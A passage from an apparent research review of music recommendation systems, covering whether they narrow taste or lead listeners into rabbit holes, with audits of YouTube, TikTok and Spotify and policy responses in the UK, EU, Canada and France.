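The share of songs people play depends partly on how a service adds unfamiliar music. A weaker bonus reduced similarity by 12.8%, about as much as interleaving did, but reduced the share of songs played by only 1.6%, about a third of the drop with interleaving. The extra reward for less popular songs reduced average popularity by 16.1% and the share of songs played by 1.5%, a slightly smaller drop. This fits the study's finding that users were no more likely to skip an obscure song than a hit, but were more likely to skip a song unlike their past music.

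Companies may consider even a 1% or 2% loss significant. Hansen notes that in past A/B tests, gains of 2–3% in offline scores had led to gains of more than 10–15% in important measures of satisfaction. If losses behave similarly, even the methods with the smallest losses could substantially reduce satisfaction in a live test. Another weakness is that the extra reward trains the model to find unfamiliar songs that people will play straight away, so music that takes eight hearings to enjoy gets no reward.

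The tests also covered only a limited range of music. Each session began with a playlist the user had picked, and the methods could only reorder the songs the user had originally received from it. If Marta picks a morna playlist, the "diverse" choices are its less typical mornas, and the methods can't offer her gamelan. The simulation also assumed that the user would respond to each song the same way whatever came before it.

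The study scores a song's "diversity" by how little it resembles the listener's past listening, not by how much it differs from the other songs in the list. Thirty gamelan pieces would all score highly for Marta because none resembles her past listening, even though they resemble each other. So the experiment measured the short-term loss from recommending less familiar or less popular songs. It didn't show that people's listening became more varied, and none of the methods chose songs to reduce the service's uncertainty.

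### Leading someone to a new style

*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to broaden individual taste, and also the smallest. Participants picked 20 songs they enjoyed and an unfamiliar genre they wanted to get into. Each then rated six sets of 20 songs over up to 14 days.

One group heard songs in the new genre from the start. The other two groups began with songs close to their taste and moved towards the new genre in small steps. To plan the steps, the researchers linked every song to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding and looked for routes along these links from each person's favourites to the new genre. For Marta, a route from morna to death metal might pass through fado, dark acoustic folk and folk metal.

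One of the gradual groups followed routes at random. The other used Thompson sampling on whole routes instead of single songs. Every route started with a Beta(1, 1) prior, and at each step the system drew a value for every route and played the next song from the 20 routes with the highest values. When a person liked or disliked a song, the system updated that song's route and, to a lesser extent, other routes with similar songs at the same step. This let it learn from a few ratings, because disliking one folk metal song also counted against other routes through folk metal.

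| Group | People | Songs liked, out of 120 | Share of new-genre songs liked | Final liking for the genre, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New genre at once | 6 | 14.3 | 12% | 1.9 |
| Gradual, random routes | 8 | 42.3 | 28% | 4.6 |
| Gradual, routes adapted to ratings | 7 | 47.7 | 40% | 5.2 |

The share of new-genre songs that people liked is a fairer comparison than the total number of liked songs, because the gradual groups heard music close to their own taste at first. By that measure, the gap between gradual and immediate introduction was large and statistically significant, but the differences between the two gradual groups were not.

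The group that started in the new genre initially reported liking it more than the others did, but that liking quickly fell. They had chosen the genre themselves and heard up to 120 songs from it, so their declining interest counts against the idea that people only need more exposure to a style. Knight's assumption could still be right, since two weeks of intensive listening is very different from years of casual encounters. But the experiment suggests that a service can spoil a new style by playing too much of it too soon, so concentrating all of Marta's exploratory songs on gamelan might backfire.

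These results are tentative for several reasons. Only 21 of the 30 participants finished the study, and those who disliked their recommendations may have been more likely to drop out. Some participants also worked for a music video company. A gradual route might end at the part of the genre closest to a person's existing taste, such as the most melodic metal, so the groups may have rated different kinds of songs. Nonnemaker and colleagues also measured liking during the study, not what people chose to play months later. Still, the result is a promising sign that a recommender can broaden taste, and a larger trial on a streaming service would be worthwhile.

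### Letting listeners ask for something new

Participants in the gradual study chose which style to explore, which solved the hardest part of directed exploration. If Marta tells a service that she would like to get into gamelan, it no longer has to divide two songs a day among 20 styles and infer her interest from skips, which might take months.

Spotify's Prompted Playlist and Taste Profile let listeners make such requests. Marta could ask for an introduction to gamelan for someone who loves morna. She could also use the same controls to narrow what she hears, by asking for nothing but morna.

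There seem to be no published figures on how many people use these features, what they ask for or whether their listening changes afterwards. The closest evidence comes from smaller studies. Nonnemaker and colleagues cite a longitudinal study in which people found a genre-exploration tool more helpful when they could adjust how closely it followed their own taste. Dingjan ran an experiment with 43 users of Muziekweb, a Dutch public music library, and reports that adapting recommendations to each person's willingness to explore and familiarity with a genre was effective. Both findings support letting people influence how adventurous their recommendations are, but neither shows a lasting change in what people play.

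Usage figures alone wouldn't settle the matter, because people who ask for unfamiliar music would probably have looked for it anyway. For them, a text box may mainly replace the search bar. It does less for the man with his forty albums, who can't ask for gamelan if he has never heard of it. The service would still have to provide any exploration for listeners like him.

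## Whether recommendations lead people down rabbit holes

The worry about rabbit holes concerns the direction in which successive recommendations move. Measures of breadth don't capture direction, because a playlist is just as varied when played backwards. More exploration would take listeners further from what they know, but that alone doesn't make it a rabbit hole.

### Three sequences from the same song

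Suppose Marta likes morna, rock ballads and heavy metal, and she starts the evening with a rock ballad. The table shows three ways the service might continue. The numbers are made-up heaviness scores, from 0 for a lullaby to 10 for the harshest metal.

| Song | Filter bubble | Under-exploration | Rabbit hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock ballad (3) | Rock ballad (3) | Rock ballad (3) |
| 2 | Heavy metal (5) | Morna (1) | Hard rock (4) |
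| 3 | Morna (1) | Heavy metal (5) | Heavy metal (5) |
| 4 | Rock ballad (3) | Morna (1) | Thrash metal (7) |
| 5 | Rock ballad (3) | Heavy metal (5) | Death metal (8) |
| 6 | Rock ballad (3) | Rock ballad (3) | Grindcore (9) |

In the filter bubble, the range shrinks from everything Marta likes in the first three songs to one style in the last three. (Real narrowing would take months, not one evening.) With under-exploration, the range stays the same, and she never hears a style she doesn't already play. In the rabbit hole, the average heaviness rises from 4 in the first half to 8 in the second.

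The entropy over styles is 0.87 for the filter bubble, 1.10 for under-exploration and 1.79 for the rabbit hole. The rabbit hole would look like the healthiest of the three in a study that measured only breadth, so the evidence on breadth from Spotify and Deezer can't rule out rabbit holes.

### Whether caution or variety would help

Cautious recommendation can prevent a rabbit hole, depending on what the service is cautious about. Every step in the last column is small, but a service that looks for something slightly heavier than the previous song can still take Marta to grindcore in five steps.

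Now suppose it recommends songs one point heavier than the average of everything she has played. After 1,000 songs with an average of 3, another 1,000 recommendations will raise that average only to about 3.7. A service that stays close to someone's long-term taste may bore them, but it will hardly lead them to extremes.

Variety can interrupt the sequence. Suppose each song is a step heavier than the last, but the service sometimes plays a milder one that sends Marta back to the start. If one song in five is milder, she needs about ten songs on average to take five steps in a row. If half are, she needs about 62. Occasional variety therefore delays her by only about five songs, and no amount of variety helps if she skips the milder songs and the service continues from where she was. Exploration could also supply the first step, if the unfamiliar song is hateful.

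The gradual routes that Nonnemaker and colleagues tested were much like rabbit holes, except that the participants picked the destination. These routes worked better than immediate immersion, which gives some support to the assumption behind the worry about rabbit holes, that people led gradually will accept what they would otherwise reject.

### How the worry arose on YouTube

In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube's recommender kept recommending more extreme videos. In her examples, which Liu and colleagues recount, videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton's videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

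Researchers define rabbit holes differently. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) cites a definition in which recommendations lead viewers of radical content to watch more similar content than they otherwise would. Recommending a series of equally radical videos would meet that definition, so it doesn't distinguish a rabbit hole from a filter bubble. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires recommendations to match the user's preferences and also become more extreme over time. They point out that many studies of YouTube looked only at whether recommendations matched preferences.

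An influential early study by Ribeiro and colleagues covered more than 330,000 videos and nearly six million commenters. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, but comments can't show whether the recommender caused this shift.

Other researchers used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform recommends. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) separated three questions: whether recommendations match a user's politics, whether the share of matching videos grows, and whether the videos become more extreme. According to Liu and colleagues, this line of work, by Haroon and colleagues, found that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically extreme content, but that the content became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations.

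The best of these audits compared the recommender with what people do on their own. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real users to estimate what those users would have seen by simply following the recommendations. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes a co-author's conclusion that randomly following the algorithm would probably give people less radical content than they typically watch. An extremist history also quickly stopped affecting the recommendations once a bot switched to moderate videos. Here cautious, mainstream recommendations seem to have made a rabbit hole less likely.

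*Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) describes an earlier audit in which accounts similarly "burst" bubbles of misinformation by watching videos that debunked it. This method requires a viewer who wants to watch such videos.

Averages can hide a small group of committed viewers. Chen and colleagues found that few people watched extreme channels and that those who did tended to subscribe to them already. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul reports the researchers' warning that even slight amplification could do harm across an audience of roughly 247 million Americans. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns how many people are exposed, and subscribers had already sought out the content.

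### Four experiments with nearly 9,000 people

Audits with bots show what a platform recommends, but not whether its recommendations change people's opinions. Liu and colleagues therefore built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans to use it. Three of their four experiments tested filter bubbles, and the last tested rabbit holes.

The filter-bubble experiments dealt with gun control (2021) and the minimum wage (two in 2022). Participants answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch real YouTube videos. Each began with a liberal or conservative video, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Roughly half the participants, chosen at random, got two recommendations that leaned the same way as the video they had just watched and two that leaned the other way. The rest got three that leaned the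 same way and one that leaned the other way. Participants with liberal or conservative views started with a video from their own side, while the researchers assigned moderates to either side at random.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. If people had picked at random, the shift would have been about 12 points for both groups.

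Opinions hardly changed. The researchers combined the survey answers on each policy into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect differences as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the effects on policy views, trust in the media and hostility towards the other party were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In some comparisons the starting video shifted moderates' opinions, so the surveys were able to detect changes.

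In their 2024 rabbit-hole experiment, Liu and colleagues didn't let participants choose what to watch. About 1,000 people watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable effect on participants' views. The researchers had to construct these series because the recommendations they collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme; on average, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

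Sessions in the filter-bubble experiments lasted about 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment (the median in comparable studies was 101 seconds) but very short for testing a theory about how people become radicals. The experiments can't show what happens over months or years, or to a susceptible minority too small to show up in the samples. They also used unpersonalised YouTube recommendations, so no feedback loop could build up, and they took place after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019.

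Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That seems fair for the claim that a few sessions radicalise large numbers of viewers. The claim that recommendations polarise people gradually remains mostly untested.

For music, the finding that participants' viewing choices followed the recommendations may matter more than the lack of an effect on their opinions. Someone can watch ten videos against the minimum wage and still support it, but much of what critics of music recommendations worry about is what people play.

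### Newer evidence from social media

Changing a feed seems to affect people's partisan hostility more than their policy views. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a field experiment on X in which changing how much partisan hostility people saw altered their feelings about the other side. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that this helps explain the mixed results of other experiments, since those that only adjust the ideological mix often have little effect. The experiment measured short-term effects during the 2024 American election, so the size of the effect may differ in quieter times.

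The wider literature has the same gap as the YouTube work. *Consensus or conflict* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026), a review of 60 studies published from 2020 to 2025, found much more direct evidence that recommenders change what people see than that they polarise people. Only some of the studies directly observed feedback over time.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) explicitly tested the direction in which recommendations drift. They ran 68 automated accounts in the United States for up to 16 days. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's assigned interest, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did. Most accounts had a divisive interest (the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or American politics) and also watched cooking videos.

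When the researchers trained accounts on both cooking and a divisive topic, cooking took over almost completely. They then trained 32 accounts only on a divisive topic and let them watch cooking videos when TikTok offered some. The eight climate accounts together saw only six climate videos. The flat-earth accounts saw 735 flat-earth videos, but cooking overtook the topic after five days. In contrast, the politics accounts saw 5,117 political videos, and their share of cooking videos stayed stable.

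This comes closest to a real test of whether variety interrupts a rabbit hole, and variety apparently did so for conspiracy topics. But cooking is very popular, and TikTok may deliberately hold back misinformation, so we can't attribute the result to variety alone. The accounts also liked every cooking video they saw, which a committed flat-earther might not do.

Accounts that favoured one side of American politics kept getting mostly videos from that side, with no drift. Four accounts that watched both sides equally got mainly left-leaning videos, and the imbalance grew slightly. But Pecher and colleagues measured which side a video took, not how extreme it was, so an account could get angrier and angrier videos from one side without the measure changing.

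Studies of minors have found a lot of harmful content, but that is separate from whether recommendations lead minors to it. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, set up accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. When the 13-year-olds' accounts only scrolled, an estimated 24% to 28% of their videos were harmful. Searching for harmful terms raised the share to 35% to 56% across all ages, but it fell back once the accounts returned to scrolling.

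A rabbit hole would have left the feed worse after the search than before it. However, the accounts scrolled on after a second at most, whereas a troubled teenager might linger on a harmful video, and TikTok's feed responds to watch time. The percentages are also rough, because "harmful" included sexually suggestive videos, the largest category, and the language model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human judges (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

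*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) used simulated teenage accounts on the Chinese services Douyin and Kwai, and classed 6.11% of 186,727 videos as potentially harmful. More than half of those were sexually exploitative imagery of children. That is alarming however the videos got into the feed, and preventing rabbit holes might not remove them.

### Deeper into a style of music

Most music listening is more like Tufekci's example of the jogger who ends up watching ultramarathons than like her political examples. If Marta goes from rock ballads to grindcore, she has become a metal fan. Plenty of people would say their own taste developed that way and be glad it did.

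Listeners also move deeper into a style without much help. *Familiarizing with Music* found that people on Deezer tend to enter an unfamiliar style through its hits, then move towards songs that are less popular and more typical of the style. This pattern in someone's listening history therefore doesn't show that the recommender caused it.

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows successive music recommendations to see whether they become more specialised. Deezer's algorithms play less popular artists than its subscribers choose for themselves, but a rabbit hole would mean that the artists become steadily more obscure, or the music steadily more intense, the longer someone follows the recommendations. Researchers could test for this with the method that worked for YouTube. They would copy real listeners' histories into automated accounts, let the app pick every song for a few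 weeks, and compare the results with what the listeners went on to choose.

Even if the app did lead people further than they would have gone alone, critics would still have to explain why that is bad. The most likely objection is that listeners lose interest in everything else, which is the same as the complaint that recommendations narrow taste.

### Extremist and hateful music

Music can also lead people towards extremism, which nearly everyone would call harmful. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, identified 40 white supremacist artists on Spotify in 2022. The ADL's *White Supremacist Music Prevalent on Spotify, While Platform Largely Declines to Act* also reports that Spotify offered the researchers' account a personalised mix of "fashwave", a style of electronic music that promotes white supremacy, and that a radio playlist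 based on one neo-Nazi metal band included another extremist band.

This shows that Spotify would recommend such music to someone. Personalised mixes draw on an account's history, and the researchers were looking for extremist artists, so the mix may have returned what they had been playing. To test for a rabbit hole, they would have had to play ordinary electronic music on a new account and see whether Spotify recommended fashwave. The metal band did appear in "Black Metal Essentials", a general playlist that ADL attributes to Spotify, and a listener with no interest in the band's politics could come across it there.

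The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research group, makes a stronger claim, that Spotify's and YouTube Music's algorithms often push similar content once a user engages with extremist music. This is plausible because recommenders generally work that way, but GNET's article gives no measurement to support it. GNET (2024) also describes playlists with coded titles that only sympathisers would recognise. It reports that Spotify, responding to the ADL findings, said it had removed 19,000 playlists, more than 12,000 podcast episodes and 160 tracks under its rules on hate. Judging by these figures, podcasts and users' own playlists may be a bigger part of the problem than songs that autoplay.

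A listener can also meet hateful music without being led to it gradually. Headphonesty's *Spotify’s Algorithm Keeps Recommending AI Songs With Hateful Lyrics, Users Report* (2026) reports a case in which autoplay followed a playlist of 1950s holiday music with a song that sounded like an old Christmas recording but had racist lyrics. The song was apparently AI-generated, and Spotify took it down. It was a cautious choice in terms of sound, because it resembled the music in the playlist. If a service judges closeness to a listener's taste by sound, staying close to that taste doesn't protect the listener from hateful lyrics, so removing such songs seems a better remedy than rearranging recommendations.

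There appears to be no published audit of music services like the audits of YouTube, and so no estimate of how often these services recommend extremist music to people who weren't looking for it, or whether they then recommend more of it to those people.

### Songs that sustain low mood

The other serious possibility is that sad songs lead to sadder ones and keep an unhappy listener unhappy. *Tag2Risk* (Surana, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) compared the well-being scores and listening histories of 541 users of the music-tracking site Last.fm, and found that those at risk of depression played more music that people had tagged as sad. *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening* (2020), also based on 541 Last.fm users, found that at-risk users listened more repetitively and that their attraction to sad music was resistant to change. In a rabbit hole that attraction would deepen, so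 this is slight evidence against one, although neither study separated recommended songs from chosen ones.

Sad music might do harm even if the songs people hear don't get sadder over time. *Music listening*, a study of 10,264 Twitter users, found that stress among depressed users was 14% higher some time after they listened to songs with a negative mood. The researchers matched these users with others to reduce confounding, but people may play sad songs because they are already having a bad day.

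How someone uses the music probably matters as well. In *Music listening patterns and their associations with mood regulation*, Wang, Cai and Wang (2026) collected reports on 5,448 listening episodes from 128 students and found that deliberately using music to manage mood was the strongest predictor of feeling better afterwards. Earlier research that they review links "discharge", or venting bad feelings through music that matches them, to symptoms of depression and anxiety, and someone could use the same sad song in either way.

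Wang, Alghamdi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Musical, Lyrical, and Network Dimensions of Music Sharing Among Depression Individuals*, go further and suggest a depression "echo chamber". They looked at songs shared on Twitter by people who said they had been diagnosed with depression, and found that Spotify playlists containing many of those songs clustered together. A recommender that learns from playlists might well keep picking songs from such a cluster. But users made the playlists, and the study didn't examine recommendations. The songs also weren't measurably gloomier than other people's. They scored the same on valence, Spotify's rating of how positive a song sounds, and were more often in a major key.

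The most direct test is *Revisiting the Digital Jukebox in Daily Life*, by Ernst and colleagues. Over two weeks, 144 people answered a total of 6,864 short surveys about their mood while the researchers logged what they played on Spotify. The link between mood and music was no stronger when algorithms chose more of the music, as would be expected if algorithms did not trap people in a mood. An earlier version of the abstract reports small effects in which music and mood matched, but algorithmic curation created no new pattern there either.

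The study covered only 144 people over a fortnight, so it could easily have missed an effect confined to a few depressed listeners. A survey of Chinese students doesn't suggest a general harm either. Zheng, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Algorithmically curated music listening and academic stress recovery in university students*, found that students who mostly let an app choose their music scored about two points lower on a 40-point stress scale four weeks later than those who mostly chose for themselves, after adjusting for initial stress. The students decided for themselves how to listen, so the app may not have caused the difference.

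None of these studies checked whether each recommended song was sadder than the last. Spotify already has valence scores for its catalogue, so it could check this in its own records. Deciding what to do for a listener stuck on sad songs would be harder. A more cautious service would keep playing the sad songs she likes. Adding cheerful music might help her out of a low mood, or it might annoy her if she had put on sad songs for comfort. Researchers testing this would need to ask listeners how they felt as well as count their skips.

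## What policymakers have asked for, and which complaint it answers

Governments have dealt with music recommendations and rabbit holes separately, and neither set of rules is mainly about whether a listener's taste gets narrower. The rules on music grew out of disputes about how much musicians earn and whether audiences still hear songs from their own country. Those on rabbit holes came from fears about extremism, compulsive use and children's mental health on social media.

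### The British inquiry

In July 2021 a committee of the UK Parliament published a report on the economics of music streaming. Several submissions had warned that biased algorithms might "reduce new music discovery, homogenise taste and disempower self-releasing artists". The first of these complaints is about too little exploration, and the third is about artists' exposure. The second could mean that each person's listening narrows or that different people's listening becomes more alike.

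Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) point out in *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* that the committee didn't explain which it meant. They suggest that the phrase may reflect a common worry that services steer people towards music they already know, which is closer to the complaint that recommendations explore too little.

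The government agreed to look into it and gave the job to one of its own bodies, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). CDEI commissioned the literature review by Hesmondhalgh and colleagues and published it in February 2023, on the same day as its own study.

The review found very little public research on how streaming services' recommenders work in practice or affect listeners. Computer scientists had written a great deal about popularity bias, the tendency to favour music that is already popular, but they had relied mostly on simulations and small public datasets. But British streaming records for each October from 2014 to 2020 showed that listening had shifted slightly since 2018 from the most popular artists and tracks towards less popular ones. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues could only speculate that the services had diversified their recommendations.

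The evidence on local artists was mixed. One study looked at the "related artists" pages of 23 Hungarian metal bands. Bands on Hungarian labels had links to an average of 1.9 foreign bands, compared with 17.3 for bands on international labels. But Spotify's researchers found that listeners' preference for music from their own country grew between 2014 and 2019. Both findings could be true if Hungarians play more Hungarian music while hardly anyone abroad comes across it.

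CDEI (2023) concluded in *The impact of recommendation algorithms on the UK's music industry* that the evidence of unfair bias was mixed and incomplete. Some services told CDEI that listeners chose about 70% of what they played and recommendations guided the other 30%. In a poll of about 4,000 adults, 22% said they got recommendations for new music from streaming services, while 39% named radio. These figures suggest that recommenders have less influence than their critics suppose, although CDEI notes that people may have first heard some of their "chosen" songs through a recommendation.

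CDEI suggested that services label playlists as the work of algorithms, editors or both, and tell users why they are seeing a particular recommendation. In January 2024 British music bodies agreed a voluntary code on transparency, aimed mainly at helping musicians understand how they are paid. Labels and explanations may reduce suspicion, which CDEI found to be widespread among musicians. But they don't change the recommendations, so Marta would still hear ten mornas in an evening.

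### The European Parliament's resolution

On 17 January 2024 the European Parliament voted by 532 to 61, with 33 abstentions, for a resolution on cultural diversity and the conditions for authors in the music streaming market. Parliament called for an EU law that would make services disclose how their recommenders work and ensure that European works are visible and accessible. It also called for action against schemes in which artists accept lower royalties in return for exposure.

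One of their proposals, a diversity indicator, comes close to listeners' complaints. It would assess the range of genres and languages available and the presence of independent authors. If the indicator covered the whole catalogue, a service with 100 million tracks would score well even if it played Marta nothing but morna. The indicator would detect that only if it covered each person's recommendations.

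The resolution isn't binding. Only the European Commission can propose such a law, and it doesn't seem to have proposed one for music streaming. But the EU has paid for research on the subject, including *Navigating Discoverability in the Digital Era* (Salganik, Wiratama and colleagues, 2024), which defines discoverability as the likelihood that people will interact with a piece of content.

### Canada's discoverability framework

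Canada defines discoverability differently. Under the Online Streaming Act of 2023, streaming services should ensure people can discover Canadian content, and the broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), decides the details. In a policy of 21 May 2026, the CRTC (2026) treats content as discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, "including when an audience member is not actively seeking" it, so making it available only through search is not enough.

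A service can control which songs listeners see, but not whether they like them. If Spotify put a Québécois folk song on a million home pages and nobody pressed play, the song would be discoverable in the CRTC's sense but hardly in Salganik and colleagues' sense.

The framework covers music and video. The CRTC suggests that services could let people filter recommendations for French-language content and put Canadian work in general playlists instead of a Canadian section. It also suggests targets for how much people listen, which would make services answerable for what their users play as well as what they see.

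None of this is binding yet, as Mondaq's *A Stream of New Policies* points out. The CRTC plans to set conditions for each service individually and to hold its first review after three years of measurement and reporting. It thought common targets were premature because there is no accepted way to measure visibility and services don't all define a Canadian song the same way. The free database of Canadian music that the CRTC (2026) launched on 29 October should help with the differing definitions. A separate consultation on audio may lead to further rules for music.

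The United States opposes these rules, and the dispute contributed to the collapse of trade talks in August 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026) reports that the regulator would implement the rules anyway. The Canadian government has been more willing to compromise on payments. Legree (2026) writes in *‘Nothing further to report’* that the government still planned to drop a separate requirement for foreign streaming companies to pay for Canadian productions. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple has since raised the discoverability rules with American trade negotiators.

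### Quebec and France

Quebec's National Assembly adopted the province's own law, Bill 109, in December 2025 with support from all parties. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.*, explains that the law requires streaming services to register and to offer an interface in French. It also lets the government regulate the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of original French-language content. In August 2026 the law was not yet in force, because the government still had to set up an oversight office and decide which services to cover and what to require of them.

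Geist, a law professor and a longstanding critic of the bill, thinks it is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter. He also argues that requiring a proportion of French content amounts to a quota, and that services might meet it by cutting their English-language programmes. That is a reasonable worry for video, but meeting a quota this way would be absurd for music. If 5 million of a service's 100 million tracks were in French, it would have to delete 75 million others to bring the French share up to 20%. A music quota would make sense only if it applied to what a service recommends.

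Quebec's French-language commissioner has since published *Écoute musicale en ligne* (2026), which gives the province a reason to act but finds that the algorithms are largely not to blame. It reports that artists who sing in French get only 12% of listening in Quebec, while artists who sing in a national language get 45% in France, 34% in Finland and 25% in Denmark. Only 22% of the rap played in Quebec is in French, whereas the national language accounts for 40% to 60% of rap listening in most of the countries studied.

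The commissioner attributes this mainly to a modest-sized market with weak ties to other French-speaking countries, widespread knowledge of English and habits inherited from earlier generations. He says algorithms don't seem to have caused the low share, but they may help keep French-language songs in a niche by favouring music that is already popular and closely linked. He recommends regulating the algorithms better, along with measures such as more French music in schools and public places. If he is right about the causes, changing the algorithms alone won't raise the share much.

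France regulates radio far more closely than streaming. Under the standard rule, at least 40% of the songs a music station plays at the main listening times must be in French, and at least half of those must be new releases or by new talent. Lawmakers noticed that stations could comply by playing the same few French hits all day, and responded with a rule against repetition, which is rare in cultural policy. Since 2016, if a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the plays above that limit don't count towards the quota.

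France seems to have no equivalent for streaming. Since 2024 it has charged streaming services a levy of 1.2% of their French revenue to help fund its national music centre. The levy may help musicians make records, but it doesn't directly affect who hears them.

### The Digital Services Act and rabbit holes

European rules on rabbit holes come from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law about online platforms. Article 27 says that platforms must explain in plain language the main factors their recommenders use and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties once the European Commission has designated them. Each year they must assess whether their services, including their recommenders, create risks to, for example, elections, public health, children or people's mental well-being, and then reduce those risks. Under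 Article 38 they must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

The Commission has used the phrase "rabbit hole effects" when enforcing the Act. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 over whether the app's design, including its algorithms, might stimulate behavioural addictions or create such effects, and mentioned radicalisation as one of the possible harms. In May 2024 it opened similar proceedings about children on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It pointed to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender. (A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides.)

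The Commission's concern is therefore partly about compulsive use rather than drift towards more extreme content. A boy who watches football clips until three in the morning may have a serious problem even if the clips never become more extreme. Whether TikTok is addictive and whether recommendations radicalise people are separate questions, and evidence about one can't settle the other.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors deal more directly with sequences of videos. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children explicitly say they want than to behavior such as lingering over a frightening video, partly so that children don't get stuck in rabbit holes.

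Britain and some American states have also regulated recommenders to protect children. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that pose a risk must configure their algorithms to keep harmful content out of children's feeds. New York passed a law in 2024 to stop social media platforms from giving under-18s personalised feeds without a parent's consent. The British rule governs what the feed contains, so it could help even where no drift occurs.

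### Which duties apply to music services

Most of these duties barely apply to music streaming. The Digital Services Act covers platforms that store material at their users' request and spread it to the public. SoundCloud clearly qualifies because musicians upload their own tracks. Spotify qualifies where users publish playlists or upload podcasts, but it is less clear whether the Act covers its main catalogue, which is licensed from labels and distributors. Spotify's public explanation of its recommendations is the kind of disclosure Article 27 requires.

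Spotify almost certainly has more than the threshold of 45 million users in the EU, yet the Commission had not designated any dedicated music service by early 2026, probably because only people who use the qualifying part of a service count towards the threshold. YouTube is designated, so people who listen to music there have a legal right to recommendations without profiling, which Spotify listeners lack.

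Even designation wouldn't make dull playlists a legal problem. Lawyers might argue that recommendations threaten cultural diversity, which the EU's charter of rights protects, but that argument would concern Europe's musical life as a whole. It would be hard to show a systemic risk from one woman hearing mostly morna.

| Measure | Problem it mainly addresses | Effect on music services |
|---|---|---|
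| UK studies and industry code | Unfairness to artists, lack of transparency | Voluntary |
| European Parliament resolution | Low exposure for European and independent artists | None yet |
| Canada's framework | Low exposure for Canadian and Indigenous work | Individual conditions still to come |
| Quebec's Bill 109 | Low exposure for French-language work | Not in force in August 2026 |
| French radio quotas | Low exposure for French-language songs, repetition | None on streaming |
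| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Lack of transparency | Applies to some, at least in part |
| Digital Services Act, duties of the largest platforms | Harmful content, compulsive use, drift | No dedicated music service designated by early 2026 |

None of these measures is mainly aimed at narrow listening. Discoverability rules could give people more unfamiliar music, but only as a side effect of helping musicians.

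### Local music and broader taste

The side effect depends on what someone already plays. Suppose Luc and Amélie, who live in Montreal, use a streaming service that starts recommending more French songs. The French share of Luc's listening rises from 5% to 20%, and Amélie's rises from 50% to 80%, with the rest in English. The policy has broadened Luc's listening, raising his entropy over languages from 0.20 to 0.50, but narrowed Amélie's, lowering hers from 0.69 to 0.50.

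At 12%, the average listener in Quebec is much more like Luc than Amélie, so promoting French songs there would probably add variety for most people. It would add less in countries where the national language already dominates the charts. Even for Luc, if the French songs are the same kind of pop that he plays in English, they would broaden his listening by language but not by style.

Exposure rules can also make listeners more alike. The easiest way for a service to raise its Canadian share might be to recommend the same few Canadian stars to everyone, which would not help a folk singer with 300 listeners. The CRTC wants services to present work that reflects Canada's regional and cultural diversity, which should discourage this. To check whether it does, the CRTC would need to measure how plays are spread across artists, as France roughly does for radio.

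Visibility is a poor measure of whether people have had a chance to acquire a taste. The CRTC suggests that services count impressions, or the times they show something to a user. The count is eight whether eight people each see an unfamiliar song once or one person sees it eight times. If people need repeated hearings to enjoy a new style, as Knight assumes, a service could meet an impressions target without anyone hearing the style often enough to enjoy it.

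Conversely, a service could greatly broaden Marta's taste without helping local musicians at all, for example by introducing her to gamelan. That would do little to satisfy policymakers in Ottawa or Brussels.

### Recommendations without profiling

Critics of filter bubbles may like turning profiling off, since a service that ignores Marta's history can't narrow its recommendations to match it. But Article 38 doesn't specify what should replace the personalised version. A platform could show the newest items, an editor's choice or whatever is most popular, and ranking by popularity is easy.

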